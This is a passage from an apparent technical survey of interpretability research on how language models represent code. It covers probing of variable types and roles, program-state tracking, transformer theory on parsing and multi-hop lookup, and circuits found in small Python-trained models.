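| Model and training language of the probe | Same language, before | Same language, after | Other languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Python | 100 | 55 | 65 and 35 |
| Llama 2, Java | 100 | 85 | 45 and 75 |
| GPT-J, Java | 100 | 95 | 25 and 55 |
| Pythia, Java | 100 | 98 | 28 and 42 |

For Java, the type usually remained readable without these heads, so some of the information must arrive by another route. North and colleagues suggest that the remaining signal is specific to each language's syntax, and speculate that models translate other languages into a Python-like representation. However, they didn't retrain the probes after removing the heads, so probes may have failed because the vectors had shifted, even if the vectors still contained the type. The experiment also measured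 only what the probes could read, not what the models wrote, so it doesn't establish that the models use these heads to handle types.

Name matching could also produce these results. A head can find the type of `x` by locating an earlier `x` and attending to the token next to it. That rule fails when two functions each declare an `x` with a different type, because the correct type then depends on which declaration is in scope. The study's abstract mentions function scope, but the experiments test only types, and North and colleagues leave scope and control structures to future work.

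### The role a variable plays

A type says what kind of value a variable holds, but not what the program does with it. For that, Vasson and colleagues used a scheme that Jorma Sajaniemi published in 2002 to help beginners understand programs. It has eleven roles:

| Role | Behavior of the variable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | keeps its first value | `xs` in `sum_positive` |
| Stepper | goes through predictable values | `i += 1` |
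| Walker | moves through a data structure | `x` in `for x in xs` |
| Gatherer | accumulates values | `total += x` |
| Most-recent holder | keeps the latest value | `line = read()` |
| Most-wanted holder | keeps the best value so far | `best = max(best, x)` |
| One-way flag | has two values and changes at most once | `found = True` |
| Follower | takes on another variable's value | `previous = node` |
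| Container | stores elements that come and go | `items.append(x)` |
| Organizer | only reorders its elements | `items.sort()` |
| Temporary | holds a value briefly | `tmp = a` |

Small changes can change a variable's role. In `sum_positive`, `total` is a gatherer. If line 5 were `total = x`, `total` would be a most-recent holder. If it were `total += 1`, `total` would be a stepper, because it would count items one by one. A model that represents these differences has to combine information from several statements, including whether an assignment is in a loop.

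Nobody could label enough variables by hand, so rules derive the roles from each program's syntax, control flow and data flow. The rules found a role for about half of the 3.5 million variables in 126,926 C, C++, JavaScript, Python and Ruby files. On 660 variables that a person also labeled, 86 percent of the roles that the rules assigned were correct, but the rules missed about a third of the roles that the person found. Agreement between the rules and the person was very good for most-wanted holders and poor for most-recent holders.

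The main test contains 4,238 pairs, each made up of a variable with a given role and a similar variable without it, in the same language. The researchers trained linear probes on four layers of each of five decoders: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen variable with the role scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and the five models averaged between 0.906 and 0.913.

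Variable names explain little of this. Replacing the names of the tested variables with neutral ones lowered the probes' AUROC by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points. The AUROC of a classifier given only the name fell from 0.602 to 0.492, which is no better than guessing. All other names and comments stayed in place, so the probes could still use the wording of the surrounding code. The probes' performance also depended on the programming language. For steppers, AUROC was 0.972 in Python but 0.682 in JavaScript.

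### Good rankings and wrong labels

On the 1,698 edits that removed a variable's role, the probes usually scored the original variable higher for that role than the edited one, but they still assigned the role to most of the edited variables.

Both results can be true because one compares scores and the other applies a fixed cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 0.5, and a probe gives `total` a gatherer score of 0.9 in the original and 0.7 after the edit. The probe ranks the two versions correctly but still classifies the edited variable as a gatherer. The hidden states reflect the edit, but the probe's score seems to come largely from features that the edit doesn't change, such as the loop, the starting value of 0 or a name like `total`.

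Probes that read the hidden state at the variable's own name did little better than guessing, because the causal mask prevents that state from using later tokens. In `total += x`, the name comes before the `+=` that makes the variable a gatherer. If an edit changes only what follows the name, the probe gives both versions the same score, and such ties count as half correct.

For the main tests, the researchers inserted another mention of the variable after the statement, as in `print(total)`, and read the hidden state there. Probes at that position ranked 86 to 92 percent of the pairs correctly in the layer used to compare positions. The inserted mention changes the program slightly, but it isn't essential, since probes also did well at the end of the unmodified statement.

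Probes may also recover more information from a model than the model can report when prompted. Vasson and colleagues gave several models the definition of a role and asked whether a variable had it. With eight worked examples in the prompt, Gemma 3 27B had an average precision of 77 percent. The probes averaged 90 percent on smaller models, although the two experiments used different pairs.

### Trying to change the role

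If the models use these representations when they write code, changing the representations should change the roles of the variables in the output. Vasson and colleagues tested this on simple Python problems with three Gemma models. They took the directions for these roles from sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into a few active features out of many thousands. In one experiment, they added a role's direction at every generated token. In another, they removed the direction from everything the layers write to the residual stream.

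Removing a direction often made the role disappear, but the program rarely worked afterwards:

| Model | Cases | Role disappeared | Also passed the tests | Passed both before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 91 | 41 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 109 | 72 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 187 | 131 | 15 | 13 |

A role can disappear simply because the model no longer produces a sensible program, so the comparison with random directions from the same layer counts only changes in programs that passed. Role directions removed roles more often than random directions by 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points and added them more often by 0.9 to 1.9 points, but all six differences could be due to chance.

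A calibration procedure also set the steering strength, with the constraint that steering must not break working programs. It set the strength to zero in ten of eleven combinations of model and role. In the remaining one, the role directions and a random direction each produced a working program with the new role in one of five tasks.

These experiments provide no good evidence that the directions control roles, but they are a weak test of whether the models use role information. The smaller models solved few of the problems to begin with. Gemma 3 4B, for example, passed 14 of 121. Many tasks have correct solutions with different roles, so a model may not need to change them. The single features used for steering identified roles much less accurately than the full probes did, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.78. Even all of a sparse autoencoder's features together lose some information, since probes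 that read hidden states rebuilt from them ranked 4 to 12 percentage points fewer of the edited pairs correctly than probes that read the original states.

### The state of a running program

Roles describe a variable's behavior over a whole run, but a model could also track the values that arise during the run. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tested this in a setting where they controlled all the training data. They used part of Karel, a teaching language for controlling a robot on a grid. The robot can move forward, turn left or right, and put down or pick up a marker.

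A 350-million-parameter transformer was trained from scratch on 500,000 random programs of six to ten operations. Each training example showed five starting grids and the final grids the program produced from them, followed by the program itself, but never the intermediate grids. After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4 percent of new tasks.

Jin and Rinard executed each operation as the model wrote a program, and trained probes on the model's hidden states to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. The combined accuracy was 63.2 percent for a linear probe, 79.1 percent for a neural network with one hidden layer, and 82.3 percent for one with two. So the hidden states contain information about situations that the training text never described.

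But if the hidden states held only the starting grid and a list of operations, a powerful probe could learn to execute the operations itself. To test this, Jin and Rinard gave the operations new meanings, ran the same programs again, and trained new probes to predict the new states from the old hidden states. If the hidden states held only the grid and the list, the new meanings should be as easy to learn as the original ones.

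In the "flip" version, left and right turns trade places. In the "adversarial" version, every operation changes: `move` becomes a left turn, for example, and `turnRight` becomes a step forward. For a robot that starts at (0, 0) facing east on an empty grid, a three-step program gives these states:

| Operation | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| `move` | (1, 0), east | (1, 0), east | (0, 0), north |
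| `turnRight` | (1, 0), south | (1, 0), north | (0, 1), north |
| `move` | (1, −1), south | (1, 1), north | (0, 1), west |

The new meanings were harder to read from the hidden states, especially for simple probes:

| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Jin and Rinard conclude that the model represents the original meaning of the operations. The linear probe gives the strongest evidence for this. A probe with two hidden layers scores only 1.7 points lower on the flip version, so a strong probe can compute most of the answer under either meaning. The adversarial version is also harder in itself, because four of the five operations turn the robot, compared with two in the original.

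The original also differs from both alternatives in that it is the only meaning under which a correct program leads to the final grids shown in the prompt. The model's record of the final grid can therefore help a probe for the original states, but not one for the new states. This could account for some of the gap even if the model doesn't simulate the steps.

The model may also represent states that its unfinished program hasn't reached yet, but the evidence for such planning is slight. The strongest probe predicted the state two operations ahead with 77.3 percent accuracy, compared with 75.6 percent for a baseline that assumes the true current state doesn't change. One operation ahead, the baseline did better than the probe, with 83.9 percent against 79.2 percent.

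### Answers that appear and then get lost

When a pretrained model works out a value in ordinary code, a probe may find the right answer before the model can use it. *From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares when each happens in short Python programs whose answer is always a single digit. The team wrote 24,300 programs in six groups, covering value tracking, arithmetic, conditionals, function calls, loops, and loops written out line by line. Most of the detailed results are for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

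For every layer, the researchers trained a linear probe to read the answer from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. They then inserted the same hidden state into a second run of the model, at the same layer. This run's prompt contained the question but not the code, so the remaining layers had to get the answer from the inserted vector. The researchers also subtracted any preference for certain digits that the shortened prompt alone produced.

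The probe usually succeeded first. When both methods found the answer at the same layer, that layer came on average 10.7 layers after the probe's first success, or about 38 percent of the model's depth. The gap was similar relative to depth in the other fifteen models. A linear probe can therefore find an answer well before the rest of the network can turn it into output.

The model again lost some correct answers before its final output. Chen and colleagues call a case "overprocessed" if both methods found the right digit at the same layer but the model's final answer was wrong. In the arithmetic programs, the share of such cases rose from 25.4 to 47.5 percent when the number of steps went from two to four. In the programs with function calls, the share that the model solved with a usable answer along the way fell from 61.1 to 2.5 percent when calls went three deep instead of one, mostly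 because a usable answer never formed rather than because it was lost later.

Some of these early successes will be luck, because there are only ten possible digits and 28 layers in which to guess the right one. If each method had an independent one-in-ten chance of guessing correctly at every layer, both would be right at the same layer at least once in about a quarter of programs. The real figure is lower because guesses in neighboring layers are correlated, and the main findings held when Chen and colleagues required success in two or three consecutive layers.

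Putting the earlier hidden state back into a later layer of the same run corrected 47.8 percent of the overprocessed cases on average. Some recovery is expected, since these states were chosen because the right answer could be decoded from them. Still, in the corrected cases the model's own later layers turned the state into the right output, so the original run had lost a usable answer.

The comparison between loops and written-out loops comes closest to testing control flow. Both versions do the same calculations, and the probe found the answer at about the same depth in both, but the answer became usable more often in the loop version. For programs that update two linked variables, Chen and colleagues copied the feed-forward outputs of two late layers from the loop run into the written-out run. This closed 82.6 percent of the gap in the correct answer's score and corrected 13 of 70 wrong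 answers. Copying outputs from a random program closed 29.5 percent of the gap.

Both programs in a pair have the same answer, so the copied outputs may simply have contained it. The experiment locates the difference in the late feed-forward layers of one model, but it doesn't show how the model follows a loop.

### Control flow

There is much less evidence on control flow than on variables. Of the researchers cited in this section, only Ma and colleagues train probes on control-flow edges and control dependences, and they lack the controls needed to separate the model's contribution from the probe's. Jin and Rinard's programs have no loops or branches. The variable roles that Vasson and colleagues study often depend on a loop or a condition, but their probes predict only what the variable does. Chen and colleagues include loops and conditionals, but they probe for the final answer, not the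 path that leads to it.

Other claims about control flow rely on indirect measurements. *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* uses tests of tokens and syntax trees to argue that models can't follow program flow, and doesn't probe for execution paths. *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code* (2026) reuses these tests to compare a transformer with a different architecture, and again uses a syntax tree test as a proxy for program flow.

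A direct test would use the same code with different inputs. In `sum_positive`, line 5 runs for `[3, -1, 4]` but not for `[-1, -2]`, although the function's text and tree are identical. A probe could predict whether line 5 runs from the hidden states after the call. To keep the probe from relying on the final answer, the test would need pairs of inputs that take different paths to the same result. For example, `[0]` and `[]` both return 0, but only `[0]` reaches the `if`.

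For now, the clearest figures come from models' answers rather than their hidden states. *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025) tested whether models can predict where execution goes next. Llama 3.1 8B, without extra training, predicted the next line correctly 53.8 percent of the time, though a rule that always picks the line below would also be right fairly often. When the model had to jump one to ten lines ahead, its average accuracy fell to 16.8 percent.

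Models trained on records of program execution predicted the next line with 99.5 percent accuracy and the longer jumps with 95.1 percent accuracy. Transformers can therefore learn to predict control flow accurately when the training data shows it explicitly. These scores don't measure how far models trained on ordinary code represent control flow internally.

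## What theory allows, and how a small transformer learns to trace variables

Probes and attention counts measure particular trained models. If they show little sign of control flow, for example, the cause could be the model, the measurement or the transformer design itself. Theorists study the design by proving which computations a transformer can carry out with suitable weights, and how many layers it needs. Whether training produces those weights is a separate question, which researchers study by training small transformers from scratch.

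### Counting brackets with one attention head

To parse code, a model has to know which brackets are still open. The nesting depth at any point is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. An attention head can only average values, not add them up, but *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) shows that an average is enough to work out the depth.

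Suppose a head spreads its weight evenly over the current token and all earlier ones. Each opening bracket has the value +1, each closing bracket −1 and everything else 0. At position i the head then outputs

average(i) = depth(i) / i

so multiplying by i gives the depth. For `f(g[x])`, with one token per character:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | `f` | `(` | `g` | `[` | `x` | `]` | `)` |
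| Value | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Average | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/4 | 2/5 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Depth | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Both opening brackets have an average of one half, although one is at depth 1 and the other at depth 2. The average alone therefore doesn't determine the depth, and the model also needs the position. Yao and colleagues' network removes the factor 1/i by normalizing a pair of numbers that both contain it, which leaves only their ratio.

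A second layer then attends to the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. After the `]` in the example, the depth is 1, and the last opening bracket at depth 1 is the `(`, so the next closing bracket must be `)`. A rule that copied the type of the latest opening bracket would wrongly predict another `]`.

The method needs precise numbers. At position 10,000, depths of 3 and 4 give averages of 0.0003 and 0.0004, and the gap shrinks as the text gets longer. Yao and colleagues prove a related limit for hard attention, an idealization in which a head attends only to the highest-scoring token. Recognizing correct nesting even two levels deep requires the number of bits per value to grow with the logarithm of the text's length. With fewer bits, the network can't give each position its own code. This requirement is modest, since 14 bits can distinguish 10,000 positions.

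Greater depth also makes the second layer's task harder, because the vectors for different depths move closer together and attention has to be sharper to separate them. The proofs therefore assume a maximum depth. Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that a hard-attention transformer can't recognize balanced brackets without such a limit. The assumption is mild for code, since programmers rarely nest deeply. Python's indentation also shows a block's depth directly, so the model only has to count brackets.

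Yao and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of up to 700 tokens, with eight types of bracket nested up to ten levels deep. Models with at least two layers predicted closing brackets almost perfectly on new strings of similar length. On strings of 700 to 1,400 tokens, models given each token's position as a single steadily growing number remained nearly perfect, but models with either of two standard position encodings did not. So a model can learn to handle nesting without learning a method that works at every length. This matters for later work on bracket counting in Python models and on parenthesis errors.

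### Parsing and other compiler tasks

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Efficient Compilers, Provably*, extend this kind of proof from brackets to Mini-Husky, a small C-like programming language they designed. They prove that a transformer can build the language's syntax trees, work out which declaration each name refers to, and find type errors.

The tree grows from the bottom up, in parallel. For `sum_positive`, the first round would create the names and constants, and the second would create the comparison, the two assignments and the `return`. The `if` would follow in the third round, the loop in the fourth and the function in the fifth. The number of rounds depends on the tree's depth, not the program's length, so a program with a thousand short functions takes no more rounds than one with a single function of the same depth.

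Finding the right declaration is harder than matching names, because a declaration inside braces stops applying when the braces close. This is a shortened version of an example from the study:

```rust
let n = 1;
let x = n;        // 1
let n = 2;
{
    let n = 3;
    let y = n;    // 3
}
let z = n;        // 2
```

The most recent `n` before the last line belongs to the inner block, so a head that only attended to the nearest earlier `n` would give `z` the wrong value. In the proof, the transformer first passes each block's scope down the tree to the names inside it. One more attention layer then finds the declaration whose name and scope both match.

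The number of layers and the width of the vectors grow as follows, while the number of heads stays fixed:

tree and declarations: O(log L + D)

type errors: O(log L + D + H)

L is the number of tokens, D is the maximum depth of the tree, and H is the number of rounds needed to infer all the types. The O means "up to a constant factor", which the theorem doesn't specify. A recurrent network reads one token at a time into a memory of fixed size, and it can find type errors only if that size grows in proportion to L.

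These proofs assume hard attention, an encoder that sees the whole program, and input that a lexer has already split into grammar tokens, so they don't cover how a model reassembles subword tokens or what a causal mask prevents it from doing. They also leave out data flow, since finding a variable's declaration doesn't show which assignment supplied its value.

If nesting has no limit, parsing becomes much more expensive. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Context-free Recognition with Transformers*, study context-free grammars, whose rules can contain one another, as when an expression contains a smaller expression. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can check every such grammar on inputs of any length. Jerad and colleagues prove that a transformer can do so if it repeats a block of layers and has blank padding tokens to use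 as working space:

| Grammar | Repetitions for N tokens | Padding tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Any context-free grammar | about log N | about N⁶ |
| Unambiguous: at most one tree per text | about (log N)² | about N³ |
| Unambiguous, with at most one nested part per rule | about log N | about N² |

The method needs few repetitions because it cuts the tree into pieces of roughly equal size and checks them in parallel, instead of climbing one level at a time. Some pieces have a gap where another piece fits, such as a loop with its body missing. The method needs so much space because it has to consider every possible cut. Even for an unambiguous grammar, 100 tokens of code would require on the order of a million padding tokens, so ordinary language models can't be parsing this way. They may handle only the shallow nesting that real code contains.

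### Following a chain of references

Variables raise a similar question about depth, because finding a value can take several lookups:

```python
b = 8
q = b
z = q
```

Here `z` leads to `q`, `q` to `b`, and `b` to 8. The obvious method is one lookup per layer, but Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky prove in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) that far fewer layers can be enough. In their k-hop task, each hop goes from a symbol to its latest earlier occurrence and then to the symbol after that, as an induction head does. The next hop starts from there. With the equals signs removed and a final `z` added as the question, the program becomes `b8qbzqz`. Three hops from the last `z` lead to `q`, then `b`, then 8.

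The saving comes from doubling. In the first two layers, every position finds the target of its own first hop. In the next layer, each position looks at its target and copies the target's pointer, so its own pointer now spans two hops. Another layer makes it four, and another eight. The number of layers needed for k hops is

layers = ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2

where the brackets mean rounding down. That gives 2 layers for one hop, 4 for four hops and 6 for sixteen, with a single head in each layer.

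Transformers can learn this method through training. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers on chains of up to 16 hops. The longest chain a model could follow roughly doubled with each added layer, from four hops with four layers to eight with five and sixteen with six. The attention patterns also closely matched the intermediate pointers in the proof. But training doesn't always produce this method. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) describes doubling as a hypothetical mechanism that differs from the one found in its experiments.

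Several proofs limit how small a transformer can be and still follow a given number of hops. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) shows that a single layer can't follow even one hop unless it is exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer needs to be. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) shows that a single layer with k heads and no feed-forward part can't follow k + 1 hops. For deeper networks, Sanford and colleagues show that the number of layers must grow with the logarithm of the number of hops, but their proof depends on an unproven conjecture about parallel computing.

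*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) needs no conjecture. It proves that a decoder with L layers can't solve a different chain task with L steps if

heads × dimension × precision ≤ n^(1/2^(4L))

where n is the length of the input. For two layers and a million tokens, the right-hand side is only about 1.06, so the theorem rules out no real model. Its importance is that it proves a limit for several layers at all.

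Sanford and colleagues prove that some attention substitutes that take less computation than standard attention can't use doubling efficiently, but *Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) presents one that still needs only about log k layers.

### Variables that keep changing

In the chain above, each variable gets its value once. If a program keeps changing its variables, the chain can become as long as the program:

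```python
a, b, c = b, c, a
c, d, e = d, e, c
```

Each line like these rotates the values of three variables, and a sequence of them can put five values into 60 different arrangements. After a thousand such lines, the value of `a` may depend on nearly all of them. Computer scientists call this kind of problem state tracking. The program is always in one of a fixed number of states, and each line moves it to another.

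Under a standard conjecture, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this for every such system and inputs of any length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the length is enough. The transformer combines neighboring steps into one larger step, then combines pairs of those, and so on. For n tokens this takes at most

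layers = 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

with the logarithm rounded up. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 tokens and 80 layers for about 262,000. Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and 440,000, which leave out the rounding. These are lengths that some transformer of that depth can certainly handle, and another construction might reach further.

They also trained transformers on sequences of such rearrangements and measured the longest input each one could track with at least 95 percent accuracy. Doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the formula. Doubling the width of the vectors increased it by only about seven tokens. Both results use the best of several training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

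The limits apply to a single pass through the network. A model that writes down intermediate results can read them again, which gives it more steps. Sanford and colleagues show that even a one-layer transformer can follow k hops if it writes roughly k intermediate tokens. A model that fails to trace variables in a single pass may therefore still succeed if it can reason in writing.

### Small transformers trained on assignments

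*Unveiling Transformers with LEGO* (2022) introduced LEGO (Learning Equality and Group Operations), the forerunner of the variable-tracing studies. Its inputs are chains such as `a = -1`, `b = +a`, `c = -b`, where `c` is +1. A model has to recognize the same variable in distant places and apply the sign next to it. The researchers often trained a model on the answers for only the first six of twelve variables, then tested whether it could continue the chain through the other six. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026) notes that work on LEGO identified local and global attention patterns that help solve the task.

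*Assign and Add* (2026) shows in more detail how a small transformer looks up a variable before adding its value to another value. In the first layer, each number attends to the variable it is assigned to, so the number's vector also contains the variable's name. In the second layer, an induction head finds the number whose stored name matches the requested variable. This matches the theory, which requires two layers for one hop.

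Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, studied longer chains. Their programs have 17 lines. The first 16 each assign a digit or another variable to a variable, and the last asks for a value. A shortened program might be:

```
b = 8
c = 3
q = b
d = c
z = q
#z:
```

The correct next token is 8. The model has to ignore the chain from `c` to `d`, which is a distractor. Each chain that leads to an answer has one to four assignments, and the four lengths are equally common. When generating the programs, Wu and colleagues favored extending chains that were already long, so the model couldn't succeed by always choosing the number at the start of the longest chain.

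The model is a decoder with 12 layers, 8 heads per layer and 37.8 million parameters. Wu and colleagues trained it from scratch on 450,000 programs, without any ordinary text or code.

### Three phases of learning

Accuracy rose unevenly. For the first 800 steps, the model learned only that the answer is a number, and accuracy stayed around 12 percent, barely better than guessing one of ten digits.

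Accuracy then jumped to 56 percent and stayed near there until about step 14,000. In this phase the model mostly gave the number on the first line, and sometimes the one on the second. It was right over 90 percent of the time when the answer was on line 1 and about 65 percent of the time when it was on line 2. This shortcut works because the first line always assigns a number, since there is no earlier variable to refer to, and many long chains start there. It works less well for one-assignment chains, whose answer can be on any line.

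After that, accuracy climbed again and passed 99.9 percent. Training runs from five other random starting points went through the same three phases. Wu and colleagues also left a tenth of the combinations of variable and number out of training. The model did about as well on those, so it had not just memorized which pairs occur.

Zhao and Du offer an explanation for why such links appear late. During training, the signal that would raise a token's attention score is proportional to the token's current attention weight. Suppose a head scores an equals sign 7 higher than the correct variable. The variable's weight is then at most e⁻⁷, or about 0.1 percent, so the signal is tiny even if the model's answer is wrong. In a small transformer trained on artificial code, the training signal for variable names stayed low at first and then rose sharply.

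In Zhao and Du's account, punctuation and other frequent local patterns crowd out the variables, whereas the plateau in Wu and colleagues' model comes from a shortcut based on line numbers. The same calculation would apply to any token that already takes nearly all of a head's attention, but no experiment has tested whether this delays tracing in Wu and colleagues' model.

### Where the value travels

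Wu and colleagues used activation patching to see how the final model finds the answer. They replaced a hidden state with the corresponding one from a copy of the program that differed only in the number at the start of the chain. If the model then gave the new number, that hidden state carried the value.

In a program containing `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q`, the value appeared first at the 8, then at the `b` on the right of `q = b`, then at the `q` on the right of `z = q`. From there it reached the `z` in the question and then the final colon, where the model predicts the answer.

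Patching individual heads showed which ones move the value. Head 6.5 (head 5 in layer 6) handles the first hop, with a smaller contribution from head 7.7. Heads 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 handle the second and third hops, and heads 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 move the result to the colon. Head 8.3 takes part in both the second and third hops, which suggests that the model represents the value similarly at each step.

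The hidden states on the right-hand sides work somewhat like entries in a table, with one small set of directions holding the number and another the variable name. Wu and colleagues used classifiers to select 10 directions for numbers and 26 for names in the 512-dimensional residual stream. Swapping only the number directions between two programs had the intended effect in 92.17 percent of cases, and swapping only the name directions did so in 87.08 percent, which shows that the model uses these directions.

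The table is an incomplete record of the program. Linear probes at the line breaks recovered only 30.87 percent of the assigned variables' values in the best layer, and the full set of values in 8.90 percent of cases. A likely explanation is that each line stores its own name and value, so no single line break contains them all. Wu and colleagues instead conclude that the model tracks only the relevant variables, but the causal mask prevents the hidden states on the first 16 lines from depending on which variable the last line queries.

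The finished model also still uses the early shortcut. When the answer is on line 1, its value goes straight to the final colon after the first layer, without passing through the chain. The shortcut works only near the program length used in training. When Wu and colleagues changed the length, accuracy on line-1 answers dropped sharply below 14 and above 17 lines, but remained high for answers on later lines. The model therefore uses both variable tracing and a rule that ignores variables, and both give the right answer on the test programs.

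### One hop at a time, or doubling?

Chains of four assignments need only four layers by Sanford and colleagues' formula. The trained model moves the value mostly in layers 6 to 9, roughly one hop per layer, and delivers it in layer 11. With 12 layers and at most four hops to follow, it could succeed without learning a method that uses fewer layers. Sanford and colleagues' models had to follow up to 16 hops with at most six layers, so they could succeed only by doubling.

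In chains of four assignments, patching could not trace the value past the second right-hand side, which doesn't fit a strict one-hop-per-layer account. The value may reach the answer by several routes, in which case changing one position wouldn't be enough to change the output.

The model also remained accurate on chains of up to 13 assignments when the answer was not on the first two lines, although it has only 12 layers. It may combine hops when a chain is long, but a simpler rule might also work. If these programs had 16 assignments like the training data, a 13-step chain that starts after line 2 has to start on line 3 or 4, so there are few numbers to choose from. Patching the 13-step programs would help decide between the two explanations, but Wu and colleagues report only the accuracy.

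### From toy programs to real code

Wu and colleagues' task leaves out much of what makes variables hard to trace in real code. Every name is a single letter and a single token, so the model never has to assemble a name from pieces or separate it from a parenthesis in the same token. The programs have no functions, scopes, branches or loops, so each value has exactly one source.

The task may not include reassignment either. The published grammar allows a program to assign to the same variable twice, but it's unclear from the description of how the programs were generated whether any do, and the sample program assigns each variable only once. Without reassignment, matching names is always enough to find the right assignment.

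## Circuits found in small models trained on Python

Wu and colleagues could follow values through their model because its programs contained only short assignments. Real Python also has docstrings, nested lists and two kinds of quotation marks, and a model trained on it learns many regularities at once. Researchers have still traced a few predictions from component to component in small models. They call the components behind such a prediction a circuit.

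### Finding the next argument in a docstring

Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, studied a model with four layers of attention and no feed-forward parts, trained on English and Python. They looked for predictions that it got right much more often than a similar model with three layers. The clearest case came from docstrings, the text in which programmers describe a function's arguments:

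```python
def f(self, load, size, files, last):
    """
    :param load: ...
    :param size: ...
    :param
```

The next word should be `files`, and the model gets examples like this right about 75 percent of the time. Several rules would produce that answer. The model could follow the order of arguments in the definition, where `files` comes after `size`. It could also count lines and give the third argument on the third line, or prefer arguments that the docstring hasn't mentioned yet. Heimersheim and Janiak think it uses at least the first two rules. To isolate the first, they added more arguments to the definition so that the other rules gave wrong answers. Accuracy fell to 56 percent, compared with 17 percent for guessing.

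They then used activation patching, with activations from a prompt in which some names were different. If a patch weakened the model's preference for `files`, the activation had carried information about the changed names. The main steps are below, with layers and heads counted from zero, so head 1.4 is in the second layer:

| Head | What it does |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | marks `size` in the docstring as the word after a `param` |
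| 1.4 | copies `size` from the docstring to the last `param` |
| 1.4 | copies `size` in the definition to the comma after it |
| 2.0 | copies `size` from that comma to `files` |
| 3.0 and 3.6 | copy `files` to the last `param` |

After the third layer, the name `size` is present at two positions, `files` in the definition and the last `param`, where the model makes its prediction. The query at `param` therefore matches the key at `files`, and heads 3.0 and 3.6 copy the word `files`. These heads give `files` only about twice as much weight as the other arguments.

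Head 1.4 copies from the immediately preceding tokens at a comma and works as an induction head at `param`. Both `load` and `size` follow an earlier `param`, and the head tends to copy the more recent of the two. The information about position seems to come from head 0.4, which gives all earlier tokens roughly the same score. Its weight on any one token therefore falls as the text grows, from about 5 percent at the twentieth token to 2.5 percent at the fortieth, which makes the weight a measure of position.

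None of these steps requires a syntax tree. The circuit finds the next argument by moving information between neighboring tokens, which works because only a comma separates the names. Default values, as in `size=None, files="/home"`, put more tokens between the names. In a short test prompt with an equals sign before the comma, head 1.4 switched from copying nearby tokens to acting as an induction head. Heimersheim and Janiak believe this helps with default values, but they didn't trace the mechanism.

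The circuit has eight heads: the five in the table, head 0.4, and two supporting heads. With all other heads patched, accuracy was 42 percent, which kept about two thirds of the full model's advantage over guessing. Leaving three more heads unpatched raised accuracy to 58 percent, slightly above the full model's. Removing two heads from the full model raised its accuracy to 72 percent, so some components reduce accuracy. A circuit that matches the model's accuracy may therefore leave out much of what the model does.

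In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) applied three strict statistical tests to the docstring circuit. It passed the test for unnecessary connections, because each of its connections mattered more than randomly added ones. It failed the tests of whether the circuit performs as well as the full model and whether the rest of the model loses all information about the task without the circuit. The heads that Heimersheim and Janiak found are important, but other parts of the model contribute too.

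### Training a model with few connections

Attention heads are coarse units, and head 1.4 shows that one head can do several things. Smaller units such as neurons are no easier to interpret in an ordinary model, because each neuron connects to thousands of others and often responds to unrelated inputs. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models so that each neuron has only a few connections.

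The models are decoders similar to GPT-2. After each training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. Training starts with all weights in use, and the number kept usually falls to its final value halfway through. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The training text is Python code generated by GPT-4 models, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive. The vocabulary has only 2,048 subword tokens. A separate table predicts the next token from the current one alone, so the sparse weights don't have to store common token pairs.

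To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, a pruning algorithm learns which nodes to keep and freezes each of the others at its average value over the training text. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel (one entry of a query, key or value), or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one entry of the residual stream. The algorithm minimizes a combination of prediction error and circuit size, and the final circuit must reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right token.

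Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense models that predicted the training text equally well. Gao and colleagues worked out three circuits by hand, taking about a day for each. They chose these three because the circuits looked simple, so the results don't show how understandable a typical circuit is.

### Closing a string with the right quote

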